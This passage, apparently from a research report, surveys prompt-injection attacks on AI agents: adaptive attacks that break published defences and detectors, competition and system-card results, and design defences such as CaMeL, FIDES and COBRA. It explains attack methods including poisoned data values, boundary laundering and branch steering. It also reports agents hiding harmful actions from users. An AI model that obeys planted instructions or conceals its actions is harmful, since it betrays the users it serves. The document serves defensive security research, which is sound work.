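SecFid's planted questions were fixed, but real attackers can rewrite an injection that fails. When researchers have done this, defences that had seemed to stop nearly every injection have often stopped very few. The newest models resist known attacks much better than models from a year ago did, but one automated attacker still succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios.

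### Why a fixed test overstates safety

A fixed, or static, test uses attacks that someone wrote in advance. With *n* attacks a₁ to aₙ, its attack success rate is an average:

static rate = (1/n) × the sum of P(success | aᵢ).

An attacker who can practise doesn't pick a text at random from this list. They keep looking until they find one that works well, so the rate that matters to the victim is closer to

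adaptive rate = the highest P(success | a) among all the attacks *a* they can find.

Suppose a test contains 100 hostile texts, of which 99 never work and one always does. The measured success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works can use it every time. Attackers can also write texts that are not in the test.

Fixed tests also go out of date. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers often test with attack texts that worked against older models, and sometimes design or train their defence on similar examples. The defence may then recognise those examples without resisting new attacks. Researchers studying image classifiers had the same problem a decade earlier, when simple variations on known attacks regularly broke newly published defences.

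### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. All their attacks followed the same cycle. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended model, keeps the most promising and uses the results to write the next batch. They ran this cycle in four ways:

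- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it when they work.
- Evolutionary search has a model repeatedly rewrite the most successful texts so far.
- People write attacks by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they allowed it plenty of computing time.

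AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text. Attacks found by evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. People also found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

Training models to resist attacks worked no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign meant for agents, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. The search raised that rate to 96% on the same model and benchmark, so the difference came from the attack texts. StruQ had stopped nearly all handwritten attacks in its developers' tests, but attacks generated with reinforcement learning succeeded in every case the researchers tried.

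They compare these failures to early attempts to protect image classifiers by training on a fixed set of attacks. Generating new attacks throughout training eventually helped, but this protected only against the kinds of attack used. Guo and colleagues' training on the instruction hierarchy also generates new attacks throughout, and people could still break the resulting model on some tasks.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants, between them, succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if anyone in the competition broke it, so a typical participant would have done much worse. The result still shows that people can find weaknesses in a defence that withstands an automated search.

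These rates don't predict how often an attack in a stranger's email will succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and did not measure how much effort that took. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the figures can't be used to rank them. But the developers had claimed near-zero attack success rates, and determined attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

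### Detectors and false alarms

Many products add a *detector*, a separate model that checks text entering or leaving the main model and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors. Their search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. After each attempt, the search received the detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. The human participants still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting.

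Keeping a detector's design secret gives limited protection. The detector MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the two runs. The search for successful attacks beat MELON 76% of the time when the attackers knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge of it. Attacks also succeeded against combinations of detectors. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of those found on the web so far.

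A detector could catch more attacks by flagging more text, but hostile text is rare. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every eight real cases. Users would soon ignore it or switch it off, so the operator has to let some suspicious text through, which attackers can exploit.

A November 2026 test shows how severe this trade-off can be. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages. Retraining cut the attacks' success rate from 87% to zero against one kind of web agent and from 91.5% to zero against another. But false alarms on harmless pages with similar pop-ups rose from 1.1% for both agents to 76.7% and 38.9%, apparently because the detector had learned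 to flag pop-ups in general. The comparison also used fixed attacks, so it did not test whether attackers could adapt to the retrained detector.

### Attacks on agents that look at web pages

WARD was one of 11 defences in that study, which tested agents that use websites by looking at screenshots and clicking. The researchers placed a pop-up on copies of ten real websites. It looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in, but its button led to an attacker's page or started a download. An attack counted as successful only if the agent finished the harmful action, for example by typing into a fake login form. In the adaptive version, a model that knew how the defence worked revised the pop-up for up to ten rounds.

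The adaptive attacks succeeded 91.99% of the time on average against agents that received both a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and 91.87% against agents that received only the screenshot. Adaptation explains only part of this success, because the fixed pop-ups had already succeeded about 81% and 78% of the time against the same defences, most of which had made almost no difference.

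The few defences that did work against the fixed pop-ups are more informative:

| Defence and agent | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-context examples, screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction, screenshot and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |

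DeAction, which checks each proposed click against the user's task, was the most effective defense for agents that received the page's elements, but it also interrupted 43 of their 60 runs on harmless pages.

All the attacks targeted Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Without any defence, about nine in ten of the fixed pop-ups succeeded against it. The pages that succeeded also worked on two somewhat larger open models, with average success rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. These results show that the defences can't protect a weak agent, but Zhang and colleagues did not test a leading commercial model, so it is unclear from their work how a strong agent would behave.

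### A public competition against thirteen models

The security company Gray Swan tested stronger models in a three-week competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, planted text got an agent checking for urgent emails to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

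Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By type of agent, the success rate was 4.8% for agents using tools such as email, 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Models with similar scores on a difficult science test often differed widely in how well they resisted attacks, so greater general ability did not reliably make a model more resistant.

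The 0.5% rate is per attempt, so it includes every participant's failed experiments. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). For each model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition.

Once an attacker has a working text, the average rate no longer describes their chances. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks, and those that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. A new attempt has roughly a 0.5% chance of working, but a proven one may be a hundred times more likely to work. That higher rate applies when the attack is repeated in the same scenario, and a real victim's mailbox would differ from the one the attacker practised on.

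The researchers also tried each attack on the other models. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed test built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safe. Gray Swan has published 95 of the attacks on Qwen, chosen because they worked on none of the closed models, so each of those closed models would have scored a 0% attack success rate on this public set.

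One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers think this indicates a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. That bound holds for an attacker with less information, but the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker with more time could exceed them. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, and all now have successors.

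### What fifteen attempts mean

The main figures for newer models come from *system cards*, in which developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. This version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

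| Model | After 1 attempt | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The most robust model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5% after 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards. This difference would, if anything, have favoured Anthropic's competitors.

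If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For Opus 5, the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, compared with the measured 2.0%. Rounding explains some of the gap, since a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula gives 37.6% and the measured figure is 20.0%, a gap much too large for rounding to explain.

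The attempts evidently don't all have the same, independent chance of success, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose Opus 5 were immune in 27 of the 28 scenarios and failed 5.6% of the time in the last one. Its average failure rate would be 0.2% after one attempt. After 15 attempts, the chance of at least one failure in the weak scenario would be about 58%, and the average over all 28 would be 2.1%, close to the measured figure. The card doesn't give the real distribution, but the example shows that a low average is compatible with a serious weakness in one scenario, and so with a high risk for a company that uses its agent for that task.

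All 15 attempts also come from the fixed collection, so the attacker never learns from a failure. When Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks a few months later, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Some requests in the second test went to an older model, which may have contributed to the rise.

### The newest results by type of task

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the lowest attack success rates so far on this enlarged benchmark: 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. The model was most vulnerable when operating a screen, where 4.1% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in other tool use. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

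The card also includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains with search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios, but against earlier Claude models. The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Shade made 200 attempts at each coding and screen scenario. Professional testers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and each browser scenario allowed ten attempts. All the models used reasoning.

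| Task and protection | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no detectors | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |
| Coding, with detectors | 12.80% (36 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |
| Operating a screen, no detectors | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) |
| Operating a screen, with detectors | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) |
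| Browser, no safeguards | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0.28% (2 of 110) |
| Browser, with detectors and a check on actions | 0% (0 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The coding rows come from a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. This better attacker raised the success rate on Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% of attempts, with the same model and the same 40 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in the defences of 2025, and it now appears in one of the most robust models of 2026. Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test that is more permissive than real conditions, but will use it as its main coding benchmark from now on.

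Detectors blocked about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 5. Attackers need more attempts as a result, but they can still succeed. At a success rate of 18.21%, an attacker needs between five and six attempts on average, and Shade succeeded in every scenario when given 200 attempts.

In the new coding test of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded only on requests answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a misuse filter flags it as possible hacking, which happened to about 64% of the requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the misuse filter had made the system more vulnerable to hostile content.

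These results don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter chose which requests the model answered, and the requests sent to another model may have contained the more effective attacks. Users get whichever model the system selects, so 56.87% better describes the product without detectors. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. It released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and these figures may not apply to it.

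Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often attacks succeeded. It lowered attackers' success rate against Opus 5 from 3.57% to 0.18% when the model operated a screen, but in the new coding test the rate was slightly higher with reasoning. For Sonnet 5, reasoning halved the success rate in the coding test. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with poisoned tool descriptions, reasoning made the attacks more effective.

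### Is the problem nearly solved?

Some people think prompt injection is nearly solved, at least for the best models. When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than its other scores (quoted in Willison, 2026). The news site The Decoder highlighted the browser-agent tests, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios.

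Progress over the past year supports this view. On an older Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-based system succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. By September, attackers who had 200 attempts at each of 14 screen-based scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 in only one. The tests changed over this period, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but those changes are unlikely to explain all of it.

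Real attackers also lack many of the advantages that attackers have in these tests. They usually don't know the user's task or the developer's instructions, and repeated failures may alert someone.

In the browser test, no attacks succeeded when Opus 5 ran with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which combine detectors with a second model that can block actions. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The zero is weaker evidence of security because the testers had developed the attacks against an older model and did not revise them for Opus 5 or its safeguards. The test could also have missed vulnerable scenarios by chance. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

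The stronger version of Shade is the most serious evidence against the optimistic view, because a low attack success rate rose against a stronger attacker, even though the model hadn't changed. This version of Shade had large advantages, but some real attackers have similar ones. For example, someone attacking an automated code review can often practise on a private copy, where nobody sees the failed attempts.

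Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. An email with a 0.1% chance of taking over each assistant that reads it would compromise about 100 out of 100,000 assistants. Many people also use models far less robust than Anthropic's. All these tests measure only harmful actions, not how often a model accepts as true a false statement that contains no instruction.

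An attacker who copies a known attack from the web now has little chance against the best-protected products. One who can practise on the same product, and has the skill or computing power to keep improving, probably still succeeds, at least against coding agents. No result so far shows that further training will stop such attackers, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Dziemian and colleagues recommend that developers also restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from deciding which actions the agents take.

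## Does it help to separate the model that reads from the model that plans?

Untrusted text cannot directly control an agent's actions if the model that chooses them never reads it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes an assistant made of two language models. The *planner* receives the user's request and can call tools. The *quarantined reader* reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content but has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker may take over the reader at any moment, so the design limits what the attacker gains by doing so, whereas training and filters are meant to keep a model from obeying hostile text.

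### How the two models work together

An ordinary program, the controller, passes information between the two models. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, it goes like this:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and tells the planner only the name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the reader and stores the reader's summary as VAR2.
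4. The planner asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller displays the summary.

If the email contains a request for tax records, the reader may follow it but can only output text. The planner could send the records but never receives the request. The controller also has to keep the reader's summary from the planner, because an attacker who controls the reader can put a new injection in the summary. Willison allows an exception when the reader picks its answer from a fixed list of categories, since the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it to the planner.

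The model that reads an email can still be misled by it, so its summary may be false. The summary might also persuade the user to copy private data into an attacker's website. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planning model would undo the protection.

### When an attacker edits the meeting notes

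The dual-LLM pattern protects *control flow* (which actions run and in what order) but not *data flow* (which values those actions use). Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that introduced a system called CaMeL to protect data flow as well.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the problem with an example from that paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner can work out the steps without seeing the notes:

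1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the reader extract Bob's email address from them.
3. Have the reader extract the document's name.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send it to that address.

If an attacker replaces Bob's address in the notes with their own, the assistant still carries out the same five steps in the same order, but it sends the document to the attacker. The notes don't need to contain an instruction, because a false address is enough. The attacker could also change the document's name so that the assistant sends a confidential file instead of the one Bob wanted.

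### How CaMeL labels values

CaMeL keeps the planner and the reader. At the start, the planner uses only the user's request to write the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It calls the tools, and calls the reader whenever the program needs a value from untrusted text.

The interpreter also labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label, one for the sources a value came from and one for the people who may read it. Anything computed from a value keeps its labels, so an address that the reader extracts from the notes keeps the notes' label. CaMeL calls these labels *capabilities*, though Hardy used that word for an object that grants access to a file.

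Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. A policy for the email tool might require a trusted recipient. The address in the example came from notes that other people can edit, so its source doesn't make it trusted. If it matches an address the user has already approved, the email goes out. Otherwise the assistant asks the user, who can reject the attacker's address. A policy that checks who may read the data can stop the other attack, because the confidential file's label would not list Bob as a permitted reader.

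The labels record where a value came from but don't show whether it is correct. If Bob's real address appears only in the notes, it has the same label as the attacker's. The assistant has to ask the user about either one, and the user must notice which is wrong. If Bob is allowed to read both files, changing the document's name makes the assistant send him the wrong file without breaking any rule.

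CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain its policies, and that users who must confirm too many actions may start approving everything. Willison shares this worry but considers CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't simply add more AI.

### CaMeL's security and its cost

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as one of several systems that enforce rules outside the model, some of which have reportedly stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that CaMeL does this with comparable task performance.

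*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an independent test of CaMeL that found a much larger drawback once the policies were on. The researchers tested two models on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, with nine attacks on each task, and ran every combination up to three times. The table counts only the runs that finished.

| Model and policies | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
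|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

With the policies off, CaMeL still separates the planner from the reader, and that separation stopped all but five of 622 attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain, such as a payment when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. The policies stopped the remaining five attacks but cut the share of completed tasks by almost half.

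These figures probably make the policies look less useful than they are. AgentDojo's attack texts are mostly designed to make an agent take a new action, while someone attacking CaMeL would try to change a value that the plan already uses, as in the meeting notes. The drop in completed tasks is also uncertain, because with only 16 tasks the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points, and because banking tasks often require the agent to act on the contents of a file. But the drop extends beyond banking. Garby and colleagues cite another test in which CaMeL with policies completed only seven of 21 Slack tasks.

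*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar loss on newly written cases. On a selection of AgentDojo's original cases, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the model was recent. On the new cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% succeeded against CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which filters untrusted text before the agent reads it, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks.

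PromptArmor looks like the better choice on those numbers, but a filter has to recognise an attack. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, attackers who could revise their texts got past the filters most of the time. CaMeL's separation holds whatever the wording, so revising an instruction doesn't help an attacker get it to the planner.

CaMeL also uses more computing. On the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences, because the planner has to write a program and perhaps rewrite it after errors, and the reader needs separate calls.

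Some of the lost tasks result from CaMeL's particular rules. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that always enforces its labels, and they proved that its label tracking is correct. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and it lets the planner *endorse* data, which means deciding in advance that the agent may treat a certain untrusted value as trusted. When the researchers removed endorsement, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

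### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a plan can run through many steps before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an assistant for a company's security team, where nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If the planner omits the approval step, the check fails only after the assistant has investigated the whole incident.

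CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, translates the program into a map of all the paths it could take and checks the rules on every path before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, it gives the planner the offending path so that the planner can repair the program. It can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as requiring that every incident ticket the assistant opens is eventually resolved or passed on. CaMeL's policies can't easily express such a rule because they apply to one call at a time.

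CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan because it allows for the possibility that a loop could run any number of times. CaMeL's own checks are still needed, because some facts, such as who may read a particular file, may not be known until the program runs.

### FIDES plans one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that also uses a planner, a reader and labels. Its planner chooses tool calls one at a time, receiving each result before choosing the next, whereas CaMeL's planner writes the whole program at the start.

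FIDES hides only the untrusted parts of each result from the planner. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planner may see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which an outsider could have written. FIDES stores each hidden part under a name, which the planner can pass to another tool or to the reader.

The labels combine by simple rules. A value computed from several others is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. For a value *z* computed from *x* and *y*,

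readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

FIDES can enforce two policies before a tool call. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

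The planner may also read a hidden value. From then on, FIDES treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

An option with fewer drawbacks is for the planner to ask the reader a question with only a few possible answers. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner asks the reader whether there is a request and sees only "yes" or "no". If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the details and passes them to the calendar tool without looking at them. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. The details can still be false, and in other tasks a hostile email could make the reader return an empty summary.

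Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out the restricted answers because few tasks needed them. Excluding cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies, and none against FIDES with policies. However, the labels were unusually good because the researchers marked every field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted. A company would have to work out which fields an attacker can reach.

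The ordinary agent completed about 84% of the tasks on average across the four kinds of simulated software, and FIDES with policies completed about 50%. Under the same policies, the ordinary agent completed about 42%, so hiding the untrusted parts recovered some of the tasks lost to the policies. FIDES recovered more with a better planner, completing 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a reasoning model.

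Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES and CaMeL. The comparisons count a task as failed if a defended agent would have needed a person's approval, but let the undefended agent do anything without approval. Many real products already ask the user before any consequential action, and labels can show which of these requests are unnecessary. In the team's tests on AgentDojo, basic labels reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the share of tasks completed. The team then built a planner, Prudentia, that knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

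### Gaps in the labelling

Labels protect data only where the software tracks them correctly. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL can treat the result as trusted. They also found a leak in how CaMeL handles conditions. Suppose a program changes a variable only if the user's bank balance is below some amount. CaMeL labels the variable as secret if the change happens but leaves it public otherwise, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the balance. This leak occurs only if the planner writes such a program, and an attacker whose text never reaches the planner has no direct way to make it do so.

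A more practical gap appears when agents give work to other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies turned off. One agent coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

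The database agent and the coordinator both kept the planted text away from their planners. The coordinator then put the summary, which contained that text, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treats the coordinator's requests as if they came from the user, so it treated the planted instruction as part of the request and added an email to the attacker. Untrusted data became trusted just by passing from one agent to another, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call *boundary laundering*.

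The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The rate for separate CaMeLs is probably low because few of the benchmark's attacks exploit this gap. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

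### Branch steering

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is much harder to isolate, because it normally looks before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write a program in advance, with many branches for what might appear. For instance, one branch closes a cookie notice if there is one, and another continues if there isn't. A quarantined reader reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

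The agent can take only actions that the planner wrote, but the reader's observations decide which ones. In *branch steering*, an attacker causes a false observation that sends the agent down a permitted but harmful branch. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The planner had included a branch for closing such notices, because most websites show them. The reader reported a notice and the position of its button, so the agent clicked the button and landed on the attacker's website.

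CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click is recorded only as a position on the screen, and the same click could close a notice or confirm a payment. Foerster and colleagues instead tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model to verify the reader's answer. Both checks missed some attacks, and making the second model stricter made it reject many legitimate actions.

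Isolation also made the agents less capable. Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but this figure allows five attempts at each task. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. The isolated version completed 62 of them (57%) if any of five attempts could count, and 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to tasks like booking a hotel room, which a user can't let an agent try five times.

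UI-TARS, a small open model, completed 29% of the tasks with isolation, compared with 24.4% without it. With isolation, a larger model did the planning, and UI-TARS had up to three attempts at each task.

Planning everything at the start also used far fewer tokens. The version based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history to the planner at every step. When given five attempts, the CaMeL version completed 65% of 60 tasks and the FIDES version completed 66.7%.

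### COBRA limits each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called COBRA. Before the agent sees any web page, the planner writes its program and then lists what each branch may do, including the websites it may contact, the operations it may perform there and the values it may use. The reader's observations still select the branch, but the agent can't exceed that branch's limits.

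COBRA checks the request that a click causes the browser to send, instead of trying to interpret the click itself. It checks calls to MCP tools in the same way. Suppose the user asks the agent to comment on a problem report on GitLab, a website for software projects. The branch allows a request that posts a comment in that project. If hostile text leads the agent to try to add a login key to another project, the browser must send a different request, and COBRA blocks it.

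The researchers tested COBRA on their own benchmark, STEER-Bench, which has 101 tasks ranging from bank transfers to changes in a patient's dosage. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks. Only 74 of the attacks could be run on other computer-use agents. These succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against the plain dual-LLM design, so the dual-LLM design gave almost no protection against attacks aimed at its weak point.

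That benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment, which are the limits COBRA enforces. The result is good evidence that the enforcement works but weaker evidence that the planner chooses the right limits, because a harmful action the planner had mistakenly allowed might not count as an attack. The attackers also knew how COBRA works but could not see the plan or adapt to it.

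Without attacks, COBRA kept 97% of the usefulness of the plain dual-LLM design, which is less capable than an ordinary agent. On 361 computer tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% as both planner and reader in COBRA. Kimi K2.5 fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. With GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS as the reader, COBRA completed 36.8%, compared with 23.5% for UI-TARS alone.

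COBRA's precision depends on a description of the operations that each website offers. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. In a test on another benchmark, WASP, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without the descriptions, all by misusing a site that the agent was allowed to visit, and none succeeded with them. Website owners may not want to publish these descriptions, and automatically generated ones covered every necessary operation in only 18 of 25 tasks.

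Some harm doesn't show in a request. If a shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA can't reliably enforce a price limit, because the price appears only on the screen, where an attacker may have falsified it. COBRA also can't judge the wording of a comment that the agent is allowed to post. It blocked 1,210 of 1,223 cases from Wang and colleagues' tests of poisoned tools. In the other 13, the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one, but the tool's server did something different with it.

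### When the steps are in the untrusted text

A user may ask an assistant to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The planner can't choose the steps without reading the list, and other people may have written parts of it. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-dependent* if the right actions depend on what the agent finds. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are data-dependent, as are 10% of its travel tasks and more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

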